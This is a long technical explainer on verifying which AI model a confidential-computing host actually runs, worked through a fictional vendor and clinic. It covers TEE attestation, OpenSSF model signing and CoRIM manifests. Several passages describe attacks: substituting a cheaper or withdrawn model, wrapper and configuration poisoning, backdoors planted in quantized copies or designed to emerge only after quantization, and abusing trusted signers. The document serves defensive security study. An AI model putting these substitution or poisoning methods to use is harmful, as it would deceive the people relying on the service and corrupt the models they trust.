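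The account test on line 3 stops an outsider who has only the key, but not the other bank, which operates the machine and has the most to gain from running unapproved code on the data. An employee there with a copy of the key could write, sign and run a program that exports every record.

### Azure confidential containers

Azure's confidential containers have a field that ties an approval to a product. The signature check happens inside the protected virtual machine, where a component called the policy enforcer decides which containers may start. The customer's security policy describes each permitted container, including the hashes of its layers (the file archives that make up the image), its command, environment variables, mounted directories and privileges. The host provides this policy at launch, and the policy's SHA-256 digest goes into the HOST_DATA field of AMD's attestation report.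 The relying party compares that digest with the one it expects.

A customer who wrote every container into this policy would have to change the digest for each software update. Microsoft avoids this with policy fragments, which are separately signed pieces of policy. The main policy contains an import statement that says which fragments the enforcer may load. pkg.go.dev, the public index of software packages for the Go language, documents four fields for an import. For Larkfield's server they might be:

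```
issuer:       Larkfield's certificate identity
feed:         larkfield/heron-server
minimum_svn:  3
includes:     containers
```

The issuer identifies the signer through a certificate chain, so the import stays the same if Larkfield changes its signing key under the same certificate authority. The feed identifies one product line and is typically the image's name when the fragment accompanies an image. The minimum SVN excludes older fragments. The `includes` field specifies which parts of a fragment the main policy will use. This matters because a fragment can import other fragments, and a customer who trusts Larkfield to list containers may not want Larkfield to add other signers.

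Microsoft's *az confcom* documents the commands for this process. For each new server release, Larkfield lists the containers in a fragment, signs the fragment with its key and certificate chain, and sets the feed and SVN. The operator can then load the fragment under the existing main policy. The digest in HOST_DATA stays the same, and the relying party doesn't have to edit anything.

If Larkfield discovers a serious flaw and everyone needs to require SVN 4, the main policy has to be edited because it contains the minimum version. The edit changes the digest in HOST_DATA, so the operator has to relaunch the virtual machine with the new policy, and each relying party has to expect the new digest. With SGX, the minimum can instead be a line in the verifier's own policy, where the relying party can raise it without the operator's help. Under both systems, a minimum version works only if the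 signer raises the counter when it fixes a flaw.

The relying party also can't tell from HOST_DATA which fragment the enforcer loaded, because the host sets HOST_DATA at launch, before the fragment is loaded. HOST_DATA fixes only the rules for loading fragments. If the clinic wanted to know which release of the server handled a record, the software inside the virtual machine would have to report it separately.

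Unlike the SGX policy, the import has no field that forbids debugging. Microsoft's tool can generate fragments in a debug mode that lets someone open a command shell inside a container. If Larkfield accidentally signed such a fragment under the right feed and with a high enough SVN, the import would accept it, so Larkfield's release process has to prevent that mistake.

Many Azure customers may be using a signer rule without having chosen one, because Microsoft's tool by default adds fragments for standard services, such as the containers that mount file shares and secrets. Customers can leave these fragments out, or set a minimum SVN for Microsoft's infrastructure fragment.

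In Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers, the guest gets a signature policy and public key from a key broker, a service that hands out secrets after attestation, and checks container images against them. Red Hat's *Support signed container images* records the feature as complete in version 1.8.0. Because the broker holds the list of signers, its administrator can change the list without giving every virtual machine a new launch policy, but everyone has to trust the broker to supply the right list.

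### What carries over to model weights

| System | What the evidence or token identifies | Who checks the signature | Limits beside the key | Use for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Signer's key (MRSIGNER) | The processor | Product ID, minimum SVN, no debugging | Product ID and SVN can become the model's name and version |
| AMD SEV-SNP | ID key, and author key if present | AMD's firmware | Family ID, image ID, minimum SVN, launch settings | Works directly if the launch digest commits to the weights |
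| Google Confidential Space | Fingerprint of the image signer's key | The attestation verifier | Status of the operating-system image, operator's account | Works directly if the container image includes the weights |
| Azure confidential containers | Main policy, which names the issuer | The enforcer in the virtual machine | Feed, minimum SVN, parts to include | Feed can become the model's name, and a container layer can hold the weights |

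Names and version counters are the easiest limits to apply to models. Larkfield could sign a statement that digest d4 belongs to Heron and has SVN 4, and the clinic's policy could require Heron at SVN 3 or higher. The withdrawn version 2 would then fail the check, and so would a small test model signed with the same key. The ban on debugging has no equivalent for weights, so it has to stay in the policy for the server code.

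Some of these systems can already cover weights if the operator packages them in the container image with the code, because a signature on the image then covers both. Confidential Space has supported one NVIDIA H100 GPU per machine as a standard feature since April 2026, so it can run a moderately large model. Google Cloud estimates that its protection against changes to the disk uses memory equal to about 1% of the disk's size, so a disk with 60 GB of weights would need at least 0.6 GB.

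On AMD hardware, an ID block approves the weights as well if the operator commits to them before launch, as Tinfoil does.

Packaging the weights with the server code is a problem when different companies make the model and the server. Every fix to the server code produces a new image or launch digest, which needs a new signature even though the weights haven't changed. Larkfield would have to approve the hosting company's code each time, or let the hosting company sign for Larkfield's weights. Signing the weights separately avoids this, but the measured code then has to report the weights' digest or verify their signature.

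None of the four systems checks a publisher's separate signature on model weights during attestation. In Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space*, the weights are the secret data that the policy protects, and the approval covers the program that may read them. Tinfoil's production service comes closer, since its router accepts releases from a named software repository and each release commits to particular weights. But the approval comes from Tinfoil's release process, so a customer who wants Larkfield's own approval of Heron needs a signature format that covers the model's files directly.

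## What does a signature on a model cover?

A model usually comes as a folder of files. Besides the weights, Heron's folder holds a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into units the model processes) and a chat template (which arranges instructions and user messages into a single prompt). OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, puts one signature over a list of all these files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues announced the format in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OMS works for models of any type and size, and the signer can use a bare key, a certificate, or keyless signing, where a short-lived certificate names an account.

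### From a folder to a signature

When Larkfield signs version 4, the signing tool hashes each file and writes the paths and digests into a list called a manifest. It puts the manifest into a statement that follows the rules of in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about software. In simplified form, with made-up digests:

```
subject:  name (optional)       whole-model digest 9b41...
type:     model signature, version 1.0
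files:    config.json           51d0...
          chat_template.txt     e7c2...
          tokenizer.json        0a9f...
          weights-1.bin         c3b8...
          weights-2.bin         77e4...
```

The tool signs the statement, so the signature covers every digest in it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes two further layers. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. A bundle, in a format from the open-source signing project Sigstore, wraps the envelope and adds the public key or certificate chain. For keyless signing, the bundle adds the certificate and details of a public log entry. The bundle is a separate file, so Larkfield doesn't have to alter or repackage the model.

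The subject is what the statement is about. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean's proposal to the tool's developers, describes it as a root hash for the whole model. The README of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* instead describes the pairs of file paths and digests as the subjects. Because the two descriptions differ, anyone writing software that reads the statement directly should test that software on real bundles.

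Signing the list as a whole stops a host from mixing releases. If Larkfield signed each file separately, a host could combine version 4's weights with version 2's chat template, and every signature would be valid. Red Hat gives this as one reason not to sign model files individually.

According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the tool by default computes a SHA-256 digest of each complete file, leaves out files belonging to git, the version-control program, and stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link (a file that only points to another location). For large models it can instead hash 1 GB pieces in parallel, so a 140 GB file would take up 140 lines of the manifest. The signer can also exclude more paths, an option Sigstore intends for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher won't distribute.

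### How a verifier checks it

Sigstore's *model_signing* documents the check, which has four steps:

1. The verifier's owner specifies a trusted key, certificate or account. The tool has no default here.
2. The tool checks the signature on the statement and extracts the signed manifest.
3. It hashes the files in the model's folder, using the signer's hashing settings.
4. It compares the new list of digests with the signed one and rejects the model if they differ.

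Red Hat tested signature verification on a signed copy of Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM language model. The copy initially passed. After the tester deleted `config.json`, the tool reported a signature mismatch because the manifest no longer matched the folder, although the signature itself was still mathematically valid.

An added file also breaks the match, unless the user sets `--ignore_unsigned_files`, an option listed in Sigstore's *Releases* that permits files outside the manifest. The option is convenient if other software leaves files in the folder. But if the server loads whatever configuration files it finds, a host could add one that changes the model's behaviour. A server that uses this option should open only the files in the manifest.

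Excluded paths create a similar risk. If Larkfield left the chat template out when signing, the verifier would have to ignore it too, and the host could then replace it. Signatures and audit statements are safer to exclude because the server never loads them. In December 2025, ralphbean proposed excluding them by default in a draft change, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*. An auditor could then add a statement to the folder a month after release, and the folder would still match Larkfield's signature.

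When the clinic uses an attested service, the model files are on the hosting company's machine, so the clinic can't hash them itself. Either a loader inside the TEE runs all four steps, or the server reports the whole-model digest and the clinic's verifier compares it with Larkfield's statement. Tinfoil hashes the files as a tree of 4 KB blocks, which gives a different value from the whole-model digest. A service that measures weights this way therefore also needs a signed statement that maps one value to the other.

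### Why the right signer can still mean the wrong model

None of the four steps checks which model the clinic requested. When Maruseac and colleagues announced OMS, it had no standard field for a model's version. They hoped to add one, along with other details, and said support for custom fields was still to come.

The statement can contain a name, but a verifier can't assume that the name means anything. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* makes the name optional, matches subjects "purely by digest", and lets the producer and consumer decide how to use names. Sigstore's example verification call includes the model's folder, the signature, and the signer's account and login provider, but no expected name or version.

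Suppose Larkfield also publishes Heron Mini, a much smaller and cheaper model, and signs it with the same key. The clinic asks for Heron, but the hosting company fills the folder with Mini's files and supplies Mini's signature. The signature is valid, the digests match and the signer is on the clinic's list, so the check passes. The hosting company could do the same with the withdrawn version 2. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes both substitutions and proposes that a policy specify the model's name and, where available, its version, as well as the signer.

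Larkfield could support such a policy without changing the format by reserving one key for Heron. The clinic would list that key, and Mini's signature would fail. But the withdrawn version 2 would still pass, because Larkfield would have signed it with the Heron key.

The verifier could also read the name in the signed statement and compare it with the requested one. This works only if Larkfield fills in the field consistently. If its staff sign every model under the name "model", the verifier can't use the name to tell them apart.

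To cover versions as well, Larkfield could add a file to the folder, perhaps called `release.json`, that gives the model's name as Heron and its SVN as 4. The manifest covers this file like any other. A loader inside the TEE can read it once the digests match. If the clinic's verifier does the checking, the host can send it the file, and the verifier can hash it and look for the digest in the signed manifest.

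For models already published, Larkfield could sign a second in-toto statement that links the whole-model digest to a name and an SVN. In ralphbean's proposal, several separately signed statements likewise refer to the model's root hash. Either method gives the clinic's policy a signed name and SVN to check. If the policy's minimum is 3, a host could still run version 3 after version 4 came out, and Kliukovkin leaves open how to require a recent version.

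### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, says that version 1.0 of the signing tool was released at the start of April 2025 and that Google was prototyping its own use. IBM signs Granite models under a named IBM account, but calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it.

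NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* leaves the choice of model to the user, who looks up the model's name and version tag, downloads the files and signature under that tag, and then runs a command that takes the folder, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate. NVIDIA gives the same certificate download for DashCamNet, one of its own models, as for Llama 3.1 70B. If a mirror site replaced one of these models with the other and supplied the replacement's signature, the command would still succeed.

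NVIDIA's signature on a copy of Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but not that Meta, which trained the model, approved it. A policy that requires the original developer's approval would need a signature from Meta.

An OpenSSF proposal would have websites that host models sign each model on upload, using access controls to decide which users can sign for which organisation. This could make signed models much more common. But a relying party that accepted these signatures would also be trusting the website's account system, and would have to check the organisation's name as well as the website's.

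Few serving systems check signatures automatically. NVIDIA's serving containers compare downloaded files with checksums, but verifying signatures is a separate manual step. For Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines, Sigstore has an add-on that checks OMS signatures before a model server starts. Kliukovkin notes that Red Hat includes the add-on in a product, but that it works only on servers the administrator has labelled and runs after the files have arrived.

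In a July 2026 study of KServe, a widely used model-serving platform, Kliukovkin examined which part of a Kubernetes system can check a model. Kubernetes can apply a policy before it starts a server, at a stage called admission. If the operator has packaged the model as a container image and the system's container software fetches it, an admission policy can check the image's digest and signature. If KServe's own download program fetches the model, the files arrive after admission, so an admission policy can't check them. This is the usual arrangement because most operators keep models as loose files in cloud storage.

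For those models, Kliukovkin proposed that the download program verify an OMS signature before handing the files to the server. KServe's developers had not adopted the proposal when the study appeared. In the strict mode, the server doesn't start if the signature is missing or the check itself fails, so an attacker who controls the storage can't avoid the check by deleting the signature. The attacker can still stop the service that way, a risk that Kliukovkin accepts.

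The study also measured how much time hashing adds on one cloud machine, with files of up to 140 GB, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. Downloading the largest model took 37 minutes. Hashing it during the download added less than 0.1%, while hashing it afterwards raised the total to 57 minutes because the machine had to read the model from disk again. For a 14 GB model, hashing afterwards added 7%. These figures exclude the signature check, which takes the same time for a model of any size.

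A signature check in KServe doesn't by itself help the clinic, because Kliukovkin's design requires trust in the Kubernetes control system, the machine and every container that shares the model's files, and the clinic's hosting company runs all of these. KServe can already decrypt models inside a TEE, using the same download program in which Kliukovkin wants to verify signatures. If that program also checked signatures inside the TEE, and the attestation evidence covered both the program and its list of signers, the clinic could rely on the result.

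### What partial signing leaves open

A publisher can sign the weights and still leave out files that change the answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) examines two kinds of these files: wrappers, which are scripts and templates that build the prompt and process the model's output, and the configuration files that wrappers read. In its hypothetical attack, the attacker takes a genuine model, changes only the wrapper and configuration, and republishes the package, so a user who checks the weights finds nothing wrong.

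The researchers compared four set-ups: a clean package, a change visible in the configuration alone, a change in the wrapper alone, and a change that depended on both files together. All three altered packages changed the output. Inspecting the individual files easily exposed the two simpler changes, but with the combined change, each file looked harmless on its own. The tests covered 15 open and closed models, including some that process images. The attack altered text after the model had produced it, so it did not involve the weights.

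A complete OMS manifest would expose any later edit to a wrapper or configuration file in the signed folder. But the wrapper is often in a different package or belongs to the server's developer. A TEE's launch measurement can cover it there only if the file is part of the measured image. A configuration file that the server reads from an ordinary disk at startup might be in neither the manifest nor the measurement. The host could then edit a template to remove warnings from every summary, and the clinic could still have valid evidence for the code and a valid signature for the weights.

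Pinning doesn't solve this if the pinned digest covers only the weights. Under either policy, the clinic should list every file that can affect an answer and make sure the signed manifest or the code's measurement covers each one.

### Quantized copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, often made by somebody other than the original developer. Suppose an independent developer called Pennick makes a 4-bit copy of Heron 4. Larkfield's signature doesn't cover the copy. Pennick can sign it, but that signature proves only that the copy came from Pennick.

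To see what is missing, write W for Larkfield's weights and Q for the quantized copy. An honest copy satisfies:

`Q = T(W, recipe, calibration data, other files; build environment)`

T is the quantization program. The recipe sets how many bits each part of the model keeps, and the calibration data records which weights matter most on sample text. Larkfield's signature covers W and Pennick's covers Q, but neither shows that the equation holds. If Pennick inserted a backdoor into Q and then signed it, both signatures would still be valid.

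Anyone with all the inputs can test the equation by running T again and comparing digests. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how often this is possible, using the 200 Hugging Face repositories of GGUF models that were most downloaded as of August 2026. GGUF is a format for running quantized models on ordinary computers. Two repositories contained no GGUF weights. For the other 198, the paper checked whether the publisher had disclosed the original weights, any calibration data, the version of the quantization program and the build environment.

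None of the 198 repositories had recorded enough information to reproduce its files, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. The source weights and calibration data were available for as many as 148 repositories, and 19 gave the program's version in their descriptions, so reproducing some of the files might still be possible despite the poor records.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed unusually much. All were copies of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The researchers compared the files tensor by tensor, a tensor being one of the named blocks of numbers that make up the weights. These are the results on x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make:

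| File | Tensors matched from the published description | Tensors matched with missing settings supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
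| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | 339 of 339 | None needed |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | Not reproduced |

The published descriptions were enough to reproduce only one of the eight files exactly. With the missing settings supplied, seven matched. One missing setting was the detailed recipe, which was needed because the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the file's label suggested. The other was whether the compiler combined a multiplication and an addition into one operation. That rounds the result once instead of twice, which can change the stored weights. On x86 the compiler's default was right, so only the recipe had to be supplied. On ARM, five of the eight files matched with both settings supplied.

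The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B was made with an older version of the program, which adapts to the processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six build configurations without finding the publisher's.

The researchers also recomputed one model's calibration data from the same sample text. None of the 186 entries matched the published values exactly, and using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Pennick would therefore have to publish the exact calibration file and sign its digest, along with the recipe, the build settings and the digest of Larkfield's weights.

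An approximate match is weaker evidence than an exact one. Liu and Tsai found that somebody could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights by one rounding step each and stay within the normal variation between honest builds. That figure rises if the verifier has to allow for more kinds of build. Their statistical test also missed a targeted change to one part of the model. If everyone compiled the program with the combined operation turned off, 4-bit copies would match exactly on both types of processor they tested. In their test, this raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.06%.

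### Whom to list for a derived model

The simplest choice is a copy that Larkfield itself has quantized and signed. The clinic then trusts one organisation for both the original and the conversion, and the policy can list the 4-bit copy as a separate product.

If only Pennick offers a suitable copy, listing Pennick means trusting its honesty and computer security as well as Larkfield's. To rely less on Pennick, the clinic can also require a signature from an independent party that has reproduced the file from Larkfield's signed weights, or it can reproduce the file once itself and pin the digest. *Attestable Audits* proposes quantizing inside a TEE, which would provide evidence of how Pennick made the file, so nobody would need to reproduce it.

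Even an exact reproduction doesn't show that the copy is safe. Liu and Tsai point out that an attacker can design full-precision weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, even if the quantization is done honestly. Pennick could also choose calibration data that damages the model in a particular way, and anyone who used the same data would get the same damaged file. The clinic should therefore run its acceptance tests on the quantized copy, not the original.

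Fine-tuning is harder to check because it is supposed to change the model. Suppose a hospital trains Heron 3 further on its own records and signs the result. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, which tie a model's digest to an identity, from provenance claims, which describe the process that produced the model. The hospital's OMS signature is an integrity claim. The hospital could add a signed provenance claim that it started from the model with digest d3, but the clinic couldn't repeat the training without the private records, so it would have to trust the hospital's claim.

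The clinic can still accept the hospital as a signer, but only for the fine-tuned model's own name. If the policy allowed the hospital to sign for Heron in general, one mistaken or stolen signature from the hospital could replace Larkfield's model for every request.

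## How does a publisher's approval reach the verifier as a reference value manifest?

An OMS signature covers only a model's files, such as Heron's weights, but the clinic's verifier also needs reference values for the server code and firmware, which come from other companies. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format, CoRIM, for all of these values. Larkfield could use it to send approved digests to verifiers in the same form as the other companies' values.

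CoRIM is an IETF draft and may still change. Version 12 appeared on 1 November 2026. That month the draft was in working group last call, the final round of comments before the group sends it on for approval.

### From the signature to the digest

The outermost layer of a signed CoRIM is a signature in COSE, an IETF format for signing compact binary data. The signed header gives the signature algorithm and the signer's name, and it can include validity dates. Anyone could type that name, so it doesn't prove who signed. The signer should therefore include a certificate for the signing key, and Birkholz and colleagues require this certificate to chain to a trust anchor that the verifier already holds. They let the verifier's owner decide how the verifier gets its trust anchors.

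The signature wraps the manifest, which has an identifier and can also name a profile and the organisations responsible for the manifest. A profile is a documented set of conventions for one kind of machine or component, such as which optional fields to use. A verifier that doesn't recognise the profile must reject the whole manifest.

The manifest contains one or more tags. Larkfield would use a Concise Module Identifier (CoMID), a type of tag designed mainly for hardware and firmware. Other types describe software packages or list the tags currently in use. A CoMID's version number is separate from the module's, so Larkfield could correct a mistake in a tag without suggesting that the model had changed.

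The statements in a CoMID are called triples because each one links a subject to an object through a relationship. In a reference value triple, the subject is an environment, which is a part of the machine with its own measurements, and the object is a set of expected measurements. An environment's name can consist of a vendor and a model, or identify one machine or a group of machines. The name should be one that nobody else is likely to use, so Larkfield could include its internet domain. The measurements can include a digest, a version and an SVN. Each triple describes one acceptable state, so Larkfield would write separate triples for d1, d3 and d4.

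### How the verifier records who approved what

The verifier builds a list of claims about the machine, called the appraisal claims set. Each entry includes an authority, the key of whoever made the claim. The verifier adds the digest from the evidence under the attester's key. If the digest matches one of Larkfield's reference values, the verifier adds a second copy under Larkfield's key.

The clinic's policy can then look for the second copy:

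```
require a reference-value claim
    about:      the weights of larkfield.example / heron
    authority:  Larkfield's key
```

This rule contains no digest. When Larkfield releases version 4, it signs a manifest that lists d4, and the rule accepts the new version even though nobody at the clinic has seen d4.

An authority can be a public key, a certificate, a certificate chain, or a digest of any of these. Under CoRIM's rules, the verifier compares authorities byte by byte, so a condition containing the digest of Larkfield's key doesn't match a claim recorded under Larkfield's certificate, even though both identify the same signer. A condition containing the certificate's digest stops matching when Larkfield renews the certificate, even if the key stays the same. The clinic has to choose one form and make sure its verifier uses it throughout.

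A condition that lists two authorities matches only a claim that has both. To accept either of two signers, the clinic would need two conditions.

### Reference values and conditional endorsements

When Larkfield lists d3, it doesn't claim that any machine is running version 3, because reference values belong to what Thaler and colleagues call reference state. An endorsement in the IETF's sense describes actual state, as evidence does, and adds facts that the machine can't establish about itself.

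A conditional endorsement adds such facts only if the machine is in a particular state. For example, a chip maker might state that a processor has certain features if its firmware is configured a certain way. Thaler and colleagues argue that the endorser has to set this condition, because it determines only whether the endorser's statement applies. The verifier's owner decides separately whether to trust the machine.

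Birkholz and colleagues describe a fictional device maker, Acme, whose manifest lists two acceptable firmware digests. A certifier has evaluated the device with one of the two and signs a conditional endorsement stating that the device holds a certain security certificate if its firmware has that digest. For a device running that firmware, the verifier ends up with three claims: the measurement, Acme's confirmation of it, and the certificate number. A device running the other firmware would get Acme's confirmation but no certificate.

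An outside laboratory that had tested version 3 of Heron on medical summaries could likewise sign a conditional endorsement for d3. The clinic could then require the laboratory's approval as well as Larkfield's, and Larkfield wouldn't have to change its own manifest.

### Version 3 of Heron in the four phases

The following simplified example shows what Larkfield's CoRIM for version 3 might contain. It is not valid CoRIM, which is a binary format.

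```
SIGNATURE   Larkfield's key, with certificate
MANIFEST    id: heron-3
TAG         id: larkfield.example/heron/3

  reference value
    environment:  vendor larkfield.example, model heron
    measurement:  weights, SHA-256 digest d3

  conditional endorsement
    if:           same environment, weights digest d3
    then add:     version 3, SVN 3
```

The version number is in the conditional endorsement because the server measures only the weights' digest. A reference value matches only if every field in it also appears in the evidence. If Larkfield put "version 3" in the reference value, the verifier would find no version in the evidence and fail to confirm a genuine model.

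Birkholz and colleagues divide the verifier's work into four phases:

1. **Validate the inputs.** The verifier checks the signatures on the evidence and on Larkfield's manifest. It discards any manifest that has expired, that an authorised source has revoked, or that doesn't come from an authenticated and authorised source. It then converts everything that remains into a common internal form, and accepts no new inputs until the appraisal is over.
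2. **Add the evidence.** The server reported d3, so the verifier records that Heron's weights have digest d3, under the attester's key.
3. **Corroborate the evidence.** The verifier compares each reference value with the evidence. Larkfield's matches, so the verifier copies the claim and records the copy under Larkfield's key.
4. **Add endorsed values.** The condition in Larkfield's endorsement is now true, so the verifier adds version 3 and SVN 3, also under Larkfield's key.

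The appraisal claims set then contains:

| Claim about Heron | Type | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| The weights have digest d3 | Evidence | Attester's key |
| The weights have digest d3 | Reference value | Larkfield's key |
| Version 3, SVN 3 | Endorsement | Larkfield's key |

The verifier accepts or rejects the model only when it applies the clinic's policy, after the fourth phase. If the server had reported an unknown digest, the third phase would have found no match, added nothing and continued. The policy therefore has to reject any model that lacks Larkfield's confirmation, because a policy that checked only for errors would accept unknown weights.

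The environment's name also prevents the Heron Mini substitution, which OMS does not prevent, because Larkfield would list Mini's digest under a different environment. If the server reported Mini's digest as Heron's, no reference value would match. If it reported Mini under Mini's own name, there would be no claim about Heron to satisfy the clinic's rule.

CoRIM can also record that trust in the digest depends on the server code. It does this with an optional trust dependency triple, which specifies that one environment can be fully trusted only if another has also passed appraisal. One reason Birkholz and colleagues give for such a dependency is that the second environment collects claims about the first, as the server does when it hashes Heron's weights. The triple only records the dependency, so the clinic's policy must still check that the server code's developer has confirmed it.

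### When the wrong party signs

Suppose Pennick, the independent developer, signs a manifest that lists d3 as Heron. The clinic's verifier has no trust anchor for Pennick, so it discards the manifest in the first phase. If Larkfield's manifest is missing, the claims set contains only the evidence, and the policy rejects the machine even though the weights are genuine.

A signer that the verifier trusts for something else is more dangerous. The clinic needs reference values for the code, so it accepts manifests from the server's developer. If that developer signs a manifest that lists altered weights as Heron, the certificate leads to a valid trust anchor. The verifier then records the altered digest as confirmed, unless it restricts the developer to code in the first phase. The developer could even name Larkfield as the responsible organisation, since that field is only text.

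The result then depends on how the clinic wrote its policy:

| Who signs the manifest | Weights listed as Heron | Policy that accepts any confirmed digest | Policy that requires Larkfield's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | d3 | Accept | Accept |
| Pennick, with no trust anchor | d3 | Reject | Reject |
| The server's developer | Altered weights | Accept | Reject |
| A thief with Larkfield's key | d5 | Accept | Accept |

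Digest pinning rules out the mistake in the third row. With manifests, each trust anchor adds a party whose manifests the clinic might accept for Heron. The clinic therefore has to specify which environments each signer may approve, not just list trusted signers.

### Conditions that require a particular authority

The clinic's rule checks the authority after the four phases have finished. An endorser may want to check it earlier. For example, the laboratory might endorse any version of Heron with a high enough SVN, but only if Larkfield assigned the SVN. CoRIM's `authorized-by` field allows this by listing the keys that must have authorized a claim before the claim can satisfy a condition. The laboratory could then approve future versions without knowing their digests.

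The effect of the `authorized-by` field is still unsettled in version 12. In the pseudocode, the verifier copies the field into its internal conditions for triples that deal with keys and for conditional endorsement series, which match a list of alternatives in order. For ordinary conditional endorsements, the pseudocode drops the field. A note in the comparison rules also marks the question of where authority comparisons apply as unfinished.

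This gap could let one signer misuse another's endorsement. The verifier compares reference values only with evidence, but it can also match conditional endorsements against claims that other signers have added. Suppose the host runs altered weights, and the server's developer signs an endorsement stating that Heron's weights have digest d3. The verifier matches d3 in the claims set to Larkfield's conditional endorsement and adds "version 3" under Larkfield's key. A policy that requires only a version number from Larkfield would then accept the altered weights.

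The rule given earlier rejects them because it requires a reference-value claim from Larkfield, which the verifier creates only by matching the evidence. Until the working group settles the comparison rules, the clinic should keep that requirement in its own policy and not rely on `authorized-by`. The laboratory could use the series form, but verifiers don't have to support it.

### Describing model weights in CoRIM

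CoRIM already has fields for a model's publisher, name, digest, version and SVN. Larkfield and the verifiers would still have to agree on how to use them: what to call the environment, how to compute the digest, and how to convert a server's report into claims. A profile records such agreements. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) covers the reference values and keys that a verifier needs for a machine with Arm's TEE technology. Larkfield could publish a similar profile for model weights at a web address, which would also serve as the profile's identifier. Any change to a profile requires a new identifier, and verifiers that don't recognize the new identifier must reject the manifests that use it.

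The choice of digest affects what a match proves. CoRIM can store a set of named digests, so Larkfield could list each file in the model's folder separately, much as OMS does. But CoRIM's comparison ignores anything in the evidence that the reference value doesn't mention. If a host added a configuration file to the folder, the CoRIM comparison would still succeed, whereas an OMS check would normally fail. Larkfield should therefore use one digest for the whole model, or the profile should require verifiers to reject unlisted files.

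For a service such as Tinfoil's, Larkfield would also have to list the root of the hash tree. It could list the root in a second reference value triple, but not in the same digest field as OMS's whole-model digest, because that field is for different hash functions applied to the same data. If another party signed the statement that a root corresponds to d3, the clinic would have to trust that party as much as it trusts Larkfield.

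Larkfield also can't reuse its OMS signature, because that signature covers different bytes than a CoRIM signature would. Larkfield would have to sign each release twice, once for people who download the model and once for verifiers. A conversion service could check the OMS signature and write the CoRIM, but the service would then sign the manifest and become its authority. The clinic would have to trust that service unless its own verifier did the conversion.

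### Signers that have no lasting key

With keyless signing, Larkfield's only lasting identity is an account or workflow known to an OIDC login provider. A policy that listed the temporary certificate's digest would have to change with every release. CoRIM has no authority format for an account name. The signature header can include the name as text, but the verifier doesn't use this text when comparing authorities.

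Birkholz and colleagues address a related case, in which an unsigned CoRIM arrives over a secure connection from a sender who has logged in with a token or password. They say the receiver should create a local authority in one of the supported formats and record the manifest under it. The clinic's verifier could treat a keyless signature the same way. It would check the temporary certificate, confirm that the account and login provider are Larkfield's, and record the claim under a fixed identifier it had set aside for Larkfield. The clinic's policy would list that identifier.

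The table that links accounts to identifiers then becomes part of the appraisal policy, and anyone who can edit the table can approve a model. The identifier also has no meaning outside this verifier, so another organisation relying on the clinic's results would have to trust the clinic's table or ask for the account name as well.

### A separate proposal for AI models

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a format specifically for models. It is a chain of signed JSON records that cover the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment, and each answer the model gives. Every record after the one for the training data contains a digest of an earlier record. The format doesn't build on CoRIM or the RATS architecture. The proposal is an individual IETF draft from March 2026, and it expired in October under its own terms.

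The record for the weights includes the model's name, its version and a digest, so it would give the clinic the signed name and version that OMS lacks. For very large models, Sharif hashes each layer separately and combines the hashes in a tree. A CoRIM for Heron could contain the same facts, although CoRIM has no standard field for training data.

For a quantized copy, the publisher records the digest of the original weights, the method, a digest of the quantization program, and the rounding error in each layer. Sharif suggests rejecting copies whose errors are too large. This might catch a crude change, but not the small alterations that Liu and Tsai found could pass for normal variation. Sharif's example record also has no field for calibration data.

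The deployment record is the most relevant to the clinic's problem. It links the digest of the deployed weights to the key the server uses to sign its answers, and it can also include hardware evidence. However, Sharif's verification steps check only the signatures and whether the digests agree, and the user downloads the keys from the provider's own website. Sharif lists a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model as a threat, but such a provider could sign a deployment record containing the expensive model's digest, and every listed step would succeed.

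To prevent this, a verifier would have to check the hardware evidence and confirm that the measured server code had reported the same digest and created the signing key, which is what a RATS verifier does. Sharif's record for the weights could serve as another source of approved digests for that verifier, but its signatures alone don't show what a machine has loaded.

### Fetching manifests

After Larkfield signs a manifest for version 4, the clinic's verifier has to obtain it. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard way to request it, called CoSERV. Version 7 of this IETF draft appeared in July 2026. A verifier can request everything about an environment, such as Heron, or a particular manifest by its identifier. The first kind of request suits a signer rule because the verifier can find d4 without already knowing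 that version 4 exists.

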